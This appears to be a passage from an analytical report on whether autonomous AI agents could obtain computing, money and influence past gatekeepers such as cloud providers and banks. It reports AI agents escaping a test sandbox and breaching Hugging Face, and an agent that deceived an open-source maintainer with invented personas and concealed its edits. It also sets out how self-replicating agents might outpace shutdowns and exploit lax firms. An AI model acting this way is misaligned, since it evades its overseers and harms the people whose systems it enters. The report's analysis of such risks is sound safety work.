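| io.net Agent Cloud | GPUs in over 130 countries | No identity check; USDC or ordinary money |

The figures come from the markets themselves or from writers who promote them. The $172 million figure for Akash, from *AI Agents Need Cheap Compute Now, Decentralized Cloud Delivers*, is particularly hard to believe. At $1.50 an hour, that would pay for about 13,000 H100s running all year, not far below Vast.ai's entire advertised stock.

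Even if the true numbers are much smaller, one agent would need only a small part of this capacity. Sixteen GPUs are less than 0.1 percent of what Vast.ai advertises. Finding sixteen suitable GPUs together is harder, because many on such markets are too small for a large model, and a model split between machines needs a fast connection between them.

These markets also expose an agent to the machine's owner, who can switch the machine off at any time. Unless the machine has special security hardware, the owner may be able to read everything on it, including the secret key to the agent's wallet, and use that key to take the agent's tokens.

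### What a month of computing costs

An agent can run its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Some of the largest have about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the agent needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two standard servers with eight each. Storing the weights at half that precision makes the model slightly worse but lets it fit on one server, leaving about 140 gigabytes for its working memory.

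The table shows the monthly cost at four prices, based on about 730 hours per month. The contract price is from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the others are from Rabbit's *What Is Akash Network?*

| Price per H100 per hour, 2026 | One server (8 GPUs) | Two servers (16 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20, lowest on Akash | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| $1.80, highest on Akash | $10,500 | $21,000 |
| $2.35, one-year contract in March | $13,700 | $27,400 |
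| $4.50, AWS | $26,300 | $52,600 |

The contract price is the most reliable, but it commits the customer to about $165,000 over a year, and a supplier would want to know who had signed. The Akash prices require no commitment, but they come from a promotional site and may not reflect what an agent could get. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that GPUs for rent without a long contract had sold out everywhere. In such a shortage, a market that charges half the going rate probably has few machines left.

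The agent could avoid most of this cost by renting a small server and paying another company for each use of a model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* names two services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and cites a developer's claim that its model can work for about a dollar an hour, or $730 a month. That is roughly a twentieth of the contract price for one server. But the agent would then depend on another company, which can see its requests and cut it off.

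### Whether an agent could pay its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that agents could soon support themselves indefinitely without a human sponsor. Its first condition is that the agent breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The paper gives the example of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make about $870 a month. This would cover the $730 for model use and leave $140 for everything else, but it would pay only about 6 percent of the $13,700 for a server of its own. The $200 figure covers a single week and comes from the builder's account on LinkedIn. The money came through publishing platforms, which normally pay a person.

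Freelance work pays better, but agents have been bad at it. In a 2025 test that the paper cites, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects to an acceptable standard. At $200 per successful project, an agent with that success rate would have to attempt about 2,700 projects a month to pay for one server. Current agents would do better. With a 50 percent success rate, an agent would have to attempt about 140, but it would still need customers willing to accept that half of its projects would be unusable.

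*Self-Sovereign Agent* accepts that costs explain why no fully self-supporting agent exists yet, but argues that an agent only needs to be profitable in one narrow line of work, perhaps only some of the time, and that running costs are falling. Model prices have fallen, but the contract price of an H100 GPU rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026.

The second condition is that the agent creates copies of itself faster than others shut them down. Suppose it has ten copies and each lasts 20 days on average. It loses one every two days, so it has to start a new one at least that often, and each copy has to earn the cost of its replacement within 20 days.

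This treats shutdowns as independent, but they probably would not be. The copies would share code, behavior patterns and perhaps a wallet, so a provider that identified one could search for the others and shut them all down at once. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects a sufficiently advanced agent to change its methods in response, but acknowledges that agents cannot yet reliably modify themselves without breaking something.

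The paper also concludes that cloud firms and governments could make such agents rarer but not eliminate them, because an agent can spread its copies across several companies and countries. That is convincing for a small agent that pays its bills and causes no trouble, but much less so for one that tries to grow. A thousand copies, each with its own server, would need 8,000 H100s and about $13.7 million a month, several times the highest estimate of genuine x402 payments on Base. Many copies could share a server to reduce the cost, but shutting down that server would then stop all of them.

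The first agents of this kind may be partly accountable anyway. The paper predicts that early developers will keep a share of the profits, either through a wallet they control jointly with the agent or through a "tax" on its surplus. Investigators could follow the payments to the developer, and a developer with a shared wallet can empty it to stop the agent from renting more machines.

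## When one permissive firm is enough

A large cloud provider can refuse to rent a computer to an agent, but the agent needs only one provider that agrees. This is the weakest-link problem, in which one permissive firm makes all the other firms' refusals ineffective. How serious it is depends mostly on how easily an agent can switch firms.

### Weakest links and best shots

The name comes from economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which separate efforts combine into a public good, something that benefits a whole group. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contribution:

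X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If each landowner builds the stretch of a flood wall along their own land, the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects them all, because that is where water comes in. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several laboratories look for the same vaccine, only one has to find it.

If an agent can use any of 20 cloud providers, protection follows the weakest-link rule, under which the laxest provider sets the level for all of them. But an agent that needs a server, a bank account and a phone number fails if it lacks even one of them, so protection across these services follows the best-shot rule, under which the best-guarded service decides the outcome.

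Economists expect people to contribute too little to public goods because they hope others will contribute instead. Hirshleifer argued that this problem is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

The encouraging half of that result probably does not apply to gatekeepers. A landowner who neglects the wall floods his own fields, but a lax cloud provider still collects rent from the agent while other people suffer most of the harm. The discouraging half fits better, because when an agent has to get past several services, each firm can leave the checking to another. Amazon Web Services does this when it relies on the bank that issued a customer's card.

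### How the chances add up

Suppose firm *i* accepts an unaccountable agent with probability pᵢ, and the firms decide independently. The chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If 20 firms offer a service and each accepts the agent 10 percent of the time, all 20 refuse with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the agent gets the service about 88 percent of the time. If it needs five such services, its chance of getting them all is 0.878⁵, or about 52 percent.

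Now suppose one of the five services has a single supplier, which also accepts the agent 10 percent of the time. The agent's chance of getting all five services falls to about 6 percent. Without a sole supplier, all 100 firms would have to cut their acceptance rate from 10 to about 4 percent to have the same effect.

The acceptance rates are invented, and making them equal overstates how well the gatekeepers block agents. If two of the 20 firms accept everyone and the other 18 accept nobody, the average is still 10 percent, but an agent that tries all 20 is certain to get the service.

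### Where the assumptions fail

Firms are easiest to replace when they sell a standard product, such as an hour on a common type of GPU from a computing market that does few checks on customers. Other suppliers have no substitute. Only one landlord can let a particular building, only one seller may have tickets for a certain band, and an agent that wants a job at a particular company has to satisfy that employer.

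Many cases fall between Hirshleifer's two rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats these rules as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contribution matters most but the others still count. A permissive firm may be slower, more expensive or too small for the agent's task, so refusals by stricter firms still hinder the agent.

Refusals are also not independent, because many banks buy identity checks from the same few vendors, and firms share lists of suspicious customers and addresses. The table shows the effect of this overlap if each vendor passes the agent 10 percent of the time and firms accept the vendor's decision.

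| How firms decide | Chance of getting one service | Chance of getting all five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 firms decide separately | 88% | 52% |
| 20 firms share four vendors | 34% | 0.5% |
| 20 firms share one vendor, different for each service | 10% | 0.001% |
| 20 firms decide separately but accept only 1% of the time | 18% | 0.02% |

Sharing a vendor helps the gatekeepers as long as the vendor is good. But if one vendor served all five services, an agent would only have to fool it once to gain access to all of them, and its chance of doing so would be 10 percent rather than 0.001 percent.

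The formula also covers only whether a firm accepts the agent at the start. A bank can close an account later, and an issuer can freeze tokens. If each account has a 10 percent chance of closing in any month, one account has a 28 percent chance of lasting a year, but five have only a 0.2 percent chance of all lasting that long. The agent would have to keep replacing closed accounts or hold spares.

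Finally, a lax firm may depend on stricter ones. A permissive exchange needs a bank if it handles dollars, and a company that processes card payments needs Visa or Mastercard. A computing market that takes payment only in crypto tokens depends on fewer firms that could make it adopt stricter rules.

### The banks behind spam

Email spammers also needed firms that would deal with them. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues measured which of those firms spammers could replace most easily. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and identified the shops behind the sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then tried to buy from these shops 120 times. Seventy-six payments were authorised, and the records showed which bank had handled each one for the seller.

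Just 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95 percent of the spam. That figure is a share of spam, not of sales. It also depends on the assumption that all shops in the same sales program used the same bank, which the test purchases mostly supported.

Spammers could replace most other services cheaply. A web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to get, and the researchers found no payment company that would open one in under five days. Over another four months of purchases, they saw some sellers switch banks, but only one new bank appeared.

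These results support both sides of the argument about agents. Although thousands of banks would not knowingly serve these sellers, three permissive ones were enough to keep the trade going. But because the trade relied on so few banks, a small number of closures could do it a lot of damage.

### What happened when merchants lost their accounts

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested that possibility by trying to place 676 orders over about two years with 40 sales programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. Thirty banks processed the 429 orders that succeeded. During this period, owners of the counterfeited brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks.

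According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card network responds to such a complaint by warning the merchant's bank, which investigates and can contest the claim. If the bank doesn't contest it, it has to prevent further sales of that kind or face escalating fines. McCoy and colleagues found that the accounts named in complaints usually disappeared within 30 days.

They also compared what sellers did after losing an account with a complaint against it and after losing one without a complaint.

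| The seller's next step | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Made no further successful sale to the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly forced sellers to change banks. Overall, sellers that lost an account after a complaint were barely more likely to stop selling than those that lost one for other reasons. For software, the share with no further sale was 38 percent after complaints, compared with 18 percent after other losses, but the 38 percent represents only six of 16 accounts. For medicines, the share was slightly lower after complaints.

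The software campaign was more thorough. One large manufacturer targeted every program and complained about each new account as it appeared, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. One Russian-language forum participant wrote that all the programs had closed, but two had kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, so it had no grounds to object.

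Moving to another bank was also expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A merchant whose account closed could lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million, as well as its sales until it found another bank.

The surviving sellers adapted. Some kept accounts at several banks. Many pharmacies disguised what they sold, and the share of their payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent. Others demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this also drove away customers. One advertiser who worked on commission said only about a tenth of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) later reported that payment companies serving counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, so permissive firms can also learn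 from each other.

### How far this applies to agents

The spam studies are most relevant to an agent that wants to sell to the public. It would need a way to accept cards, and someone would have to be responsible to the bank for refunds. An agent that only buys things does not need a merchant account and could use a borrowed card or tokens, neither of which these studies tested. Some sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, with little success, but they needed ordinary shoppers to use it. An agent that buys computing power needs only one seller that accepts tokens.

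Spam is also easy to find because it has to reach customers. Brand owners could buy the advertised products, trace the payment to a bank and complain. An agent that quietly rents a server may have no victim to complain about it.

The sellers who survived, however, had money, staff and years of contacts in the payment business. A small agent with a server bill due in days may not be able to wait weeks for a new account. The weakest-link problem is therefore most serious with agents that need little money or have reserves, and less serious with agents that need a large, steady income from the public.

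### An exchange that returned under another name

A permissive firm can also make itself hard to block. Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in Estonia in 2019, operated mainly from Moscow. The United States sanctioned it in 2022, but US prosecutors said it kept dealing with American firms. According to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*, court documents said it moved its funds to new wallets every day, which made it almost impossible for US exchanges to recognise and block them.

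US, German and Finnish authorities shut Garantex down in March 2025. A successor called Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan, appeared soon after. The Hacker News' *US sanctions Garantex and Grinex* (2025) quotes TRM Labs as saying that Garantex's leaders had apparently had a contingency plan ready for months. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025.

The new sanctions seem to have barely reduced Grinex's volume. Sypalo (2026), in *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension*, estimates that Grinex processed $9.25 billion after they took effect and its monthly volume fell by only 12.8 percent. Sypalo works for a company that sells blockchain analysis, so someone independent should check these estimates. Grinex suspended operations in April 2026 because of a hack in which it lost about $15 million, according to TRM Labs' *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot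 Hit*.

Grinex still needed other firms. Sypalo attributes almost 30 percent of Grinex's total volume to dealings with centralised exchanges. The companies that run those exchanges could have hurt Grinex by refusing its transfers, but they would first have had to recognise its wallets.

The case suggests that shutting down a lax firm may do little to limit agents if its owners can reopen elsewhere with the same customers. It is weaker evidence that agents could build such a firm themselves, because Garantex had experienced managers and, according to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*, had processed $96 billion in transactions.

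### Making lax firms stricter

A minimum legal standard would require every firm that offers a service to make certain checks. In the earlier example, cutting each firm's acceptance rate from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the agent's chance of getting all five services from 52 percent to 0.02 percent. But the benefit depends on nearly every firm complying. If each service has one firm in a country without the rule, and that firm accepts everyone, the agent can still get all five.

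Such countries exist. The US Treasury says in *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance* that Iranian actors have used "unlicensed or lightly regulated" exchanges to move money. Governments may also disagree about what should be illegal. Levchenko and colleagues noted that selling the spammers' products may have been legal where the spammers' banks were based.

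Liability would change a lax firm's incentives more directly, because the firm would have to pay for some of the harm done by customers it should have refused. The merchant banks in the spam studies already had some liability. They had to cover refunds if a seller disappeared, so they held back part of the sellers' revenue. A cloud provider that was liable for attacks from its machines might likewise ask anonymous customers for a large deposit. The deposit would stop only agents that couldn't afford it, and liability would have little effect on a firm that has few assets or is beyond the reach of the victims' courts.

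Some of those firms depend on companies that can pressure them. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that sign up high-risk online merchants. It required closer checks and at least $100 million in equity capital, and it raised fines for violations. A small foreign bank could refuse to comply, but it would risk losing access to Visa.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that banks that issue cards to Americans refuse certain categories of online payment to the banks known to serve spammers. Investigators could update the list of these banks after a few test purchases, faster than a seller could get a new merchant account. US card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

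Correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them, can apply the same kind of pressure to a bank that needs dollars. Governments can also order firms to cut ties with a company. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Coordinated Actions Against Illicit Russian Virtual Currency Exchanges* says that FinCEN issued an order naming the Russian exchanger PM2BTC a "primary money laundering concern". Such an order can restrict US financial firms' dealings with the company.

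Upstream pressure looks like the most promising remedy where a lax firm depends on cards or dollars, because there are few networks to persuade and they can act across borders. It is much weaker against a market that uses tokens for payment. The owners of individual machines on such a market also have little to lose if it closes, because they can offer their machines elsewhere.

### Lawful customers with nowhere else to go

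All of these remedies can also shut out honest people. Many banks refuse whole categories of business, such as online pharmacies and pornography, whether or not a company is breaking the law. McCoy and colleagues reported that a high-risk merchant might pay a payment processor 10 percent or more of its revenue, compared with less than 2 percent for an ordinary shop. The blocklist that Levchenko and colleagues proposed would stop a licensed pharmacy's sales to Americans if the pharmacy used the same bank as a spammer.

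Firms may also refuse to serve whole countries. In October 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange KuCoin stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus, the third major exchange that month to announce such restrictions, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). A rule based on nationality or residence excludes people trying to protect their savings as well as people evading sanctions. Some of those excluded may turn to exchanges like Grinex, which would then earn more from being permissive.

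An honest customer who has been refused by mistake benefits when one willing bank is enough. Suppose each of 20 banks wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest applicants. If the banks decide independently, almost everyone can find one that will accept them, but if they all follow the same list, 50,000 out of every million honest applicants cannot open an account anywhere. Shared decisions are so effective against an unaccountable agent because it, too, has no other bank to try.

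A delegated agent put on shops' shared blocklist by mistake would be as stuck as those applicants. Firms could reduce that risk by sharing the evidence behind a refusal and letting each shop decide for itself, but some shops would then sell to agents that others had refused.

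## Routes to influence that need no commercial partner

Shops, banks and cloud providers can refuse an agent only when it asks them for something. An agent might also gain power without buying anything, and the ways it could do so differ in whose consent they need.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | What the agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a system | Nobody's | Data, passwords, the use of machines |
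| Persuasion | The people it persuades | Support, money, actions in their own names |
| Adoption by an institution | That institution's | Its accounts, staff and legal authority |

Any of them may still lead back to a gatekeeper, because influence that lasts usually takes money, machines or human labour.

### Breaking in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had sold them anything or approved them as customers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. The attack wound down after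 many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR does not know why. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the test. By July 25 it had stopped running the model mainly responsible.

The intrusion is strong evidence that an agent can reach other people's resources without their agreement, which Carlsmith warned that a system skilled at hacking might do. It is weaker evidence that an agent can keep what it takes. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. The agents were also running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the model.

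To keep running without a hosting provider, an agent would also have to steal machines. Servers that can run a large model are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use. Similarly, the issuer or a bank may freeze stolen money.

An agent that steals what it needs doesn't have to find a willing seller, but the victim can still respond. That response may come too late if the agent only wants to copy a secret or cause damage. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days, which would be plenty of time for either.

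### Persuading people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

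| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

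The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg's team held it to roughly their reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The advantage seems to come from how many factual claims the AI can make, whether or not they are true, and participants were bad at noticing which persuaders made false claims. A platform that limited the length and frequency of messages might remove much of this advantage, though an agent with many accounts could still reach more people than a human.

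In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### From donations to political power

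The donation result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But the participants were giving away money they had just received, to a well-known charity, and nobody was arguing against donating. A voter, by contrast, hears from rival campaigns and may have strong loyalties. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a political campaign first has to get people to talk to it.

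At a hypothetical acceptance rate of one in 200, an agent would have to contact 20 million people to hold such conversations with 100,000 voters. Messaging on that scale would need many accounts or phone numbers, and platforms and phone companies would have a good chance of noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks limit whom a persuasive AI can reach, and that in mass persuasion, exposure may matter more than skill.

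The effects also faded. When Hackenburg's team recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Fading matters less to a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election than to someone who needs lasting support. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test that.

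An agent that persuades people to give it money may still need a bank account to receive it. At 21 pence per conversation, it would also need more than 47,000 conversations to collect £10,000. It could avoid collecting money by persuading a supporter to rent a server in their own name. The supporter could pass the same checks as a paid accomplice, but would do it for free. People's willingness to give up part of a £1 bonus is poor evidence of how many would take that risk.

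### The maintainer who said no

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to persuade somebody with more at stake. The agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, was supposed to solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how it instead tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers and invented several people to press for approval. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the change.

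AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. It found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. It cannot be sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent may try this kind of deception without being told to, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

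The maintainer could inspect the code and would have been partly responsible for any damage. Neither was true of participants in the persuasion experiments, which may help explain why they were easier to persuade. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. An agent can also try other projects. If each maintainer independently had a 2 percent chance of approving the code, an agent that approached 50 of them would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

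The attempt also involved a commercial platform. According to the technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agent created an account on GitHub, which hosts the project, before approaching the maintainer. GitHub could have stopped the attempt at that point, but the account was enough for the agent to start contacting people. GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind only after AISI reported it.

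### Working inside an institution

An AI system adopted by an institution can use the institution's existing resources. For example, a manufacturer might let an agent choose suppliers and approve payments. The bank verified the manufacturer years ago, the suppliers already know the company, and its employees carry out the orders.

| Institution | What it can give an AI system | Who might still object |
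|---|---|---|
| Company | Bank accounts, contracts, instructions to staff | Banks, suppliers, courts |
| Government | Decisions on taxes, benefits and permits, which officials enforce | Courts, voters, other governments |
| Army | Influence over intelligence, supplies and orders | Commanders, the civilian government |
| AI laboratory | Computing power and a role in training later models | Investors, chip suppliers, regulators |

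An AI laboratory supplies the machines its agents run on, so they don't need to rent any. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at its own expense for the July tests. A government is the hardest institution for outsiders to refuse, because it makes the rules that banks follow.

A company that adopts an AI agent can still restrict what the agent may sign or spend, and can switch it off. The risk of losing control grows if the company widens the agent's authority until managers merely approve what it recommends.

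### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could make humanity lose its influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They focus on the economy, culture and states, which they think mostly serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

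If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. About 60 percent of US economic output is paid to workers, and most people rely on that income to buy things. Workers cannot pressure a company by striking if it no longer needs them. A government that taxes AI companies' profits rather than people's wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses also reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

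People might remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy's direction. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

The argument depends heavily on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that delegate more. Suppose, for example, that it costs $20 for a person to review an AI system's decision, the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, and each mistake would cost the company $1,000. Review saves money only while more than about 2.2 percent of decisions are wrong, and the company does better without it once the error rate falls below that. If a mistake would cost $100,000, review is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.02 percent, so companies would probably keep people in charge of their largest decisions much longer.

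### Whether organisations would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to answering this when they argue that organisations will want to keep control and will get better at it. They predict that people will invent new forms of human control as advanced AI spreads. A company might, for example, review only large or unusual decisions, which would cost much less than reviewing everything. On accidents, they compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build unsafe reactors, because the harm from an accident would be local and nuclear power provoked a strong backlash.

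This is a good answer to the worry that companies will adopt unreliable AI, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument works even if the AI is reliable. A company that saves money by replacing its staff with reliable AI won't have an accident that makes it stop. The damage to people's bargaining power is spread across society, so no single company has much reason to change course.

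It is also unclear how much authority Narayanan expects people to keep. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads his comments as implying that AI would make most of the decisions now made by a chief executive such as Tim Cook, though its author worries about having misunderstood him. If that reading is right, an organisation could remain formally in control while its leaders decided very little.

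*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls for technical progress on alignment as well as better governance. OpenAI's experience gives some support to that view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced an alert to the agents' activity in late June but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has more expertise than most adopters and strong reasons to avoid such an incident, so others may do worse.

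But OpenAI did regain control once it understood what was happening, and it could do without an experimental model. A company that had dismissed the staff who knew how to run its purchasing would find it much harder to switch off the agent that replaced them. That dependence builds up slowly and would be a better sign of lost control than the number of AI systems a company uses.

Outside organizations can still limit a company that depends on AI. A bank can close its account, and a supplier can refuse its orders. They will usually do so because of the company's conduct, since they may not know or care whether a person made its decisions. But banks and suppliers face the same competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI. If a bank lets AI decide which customers to keep, and its staff rarely overrule it, the bank's refusals will no longer be much of a human check.
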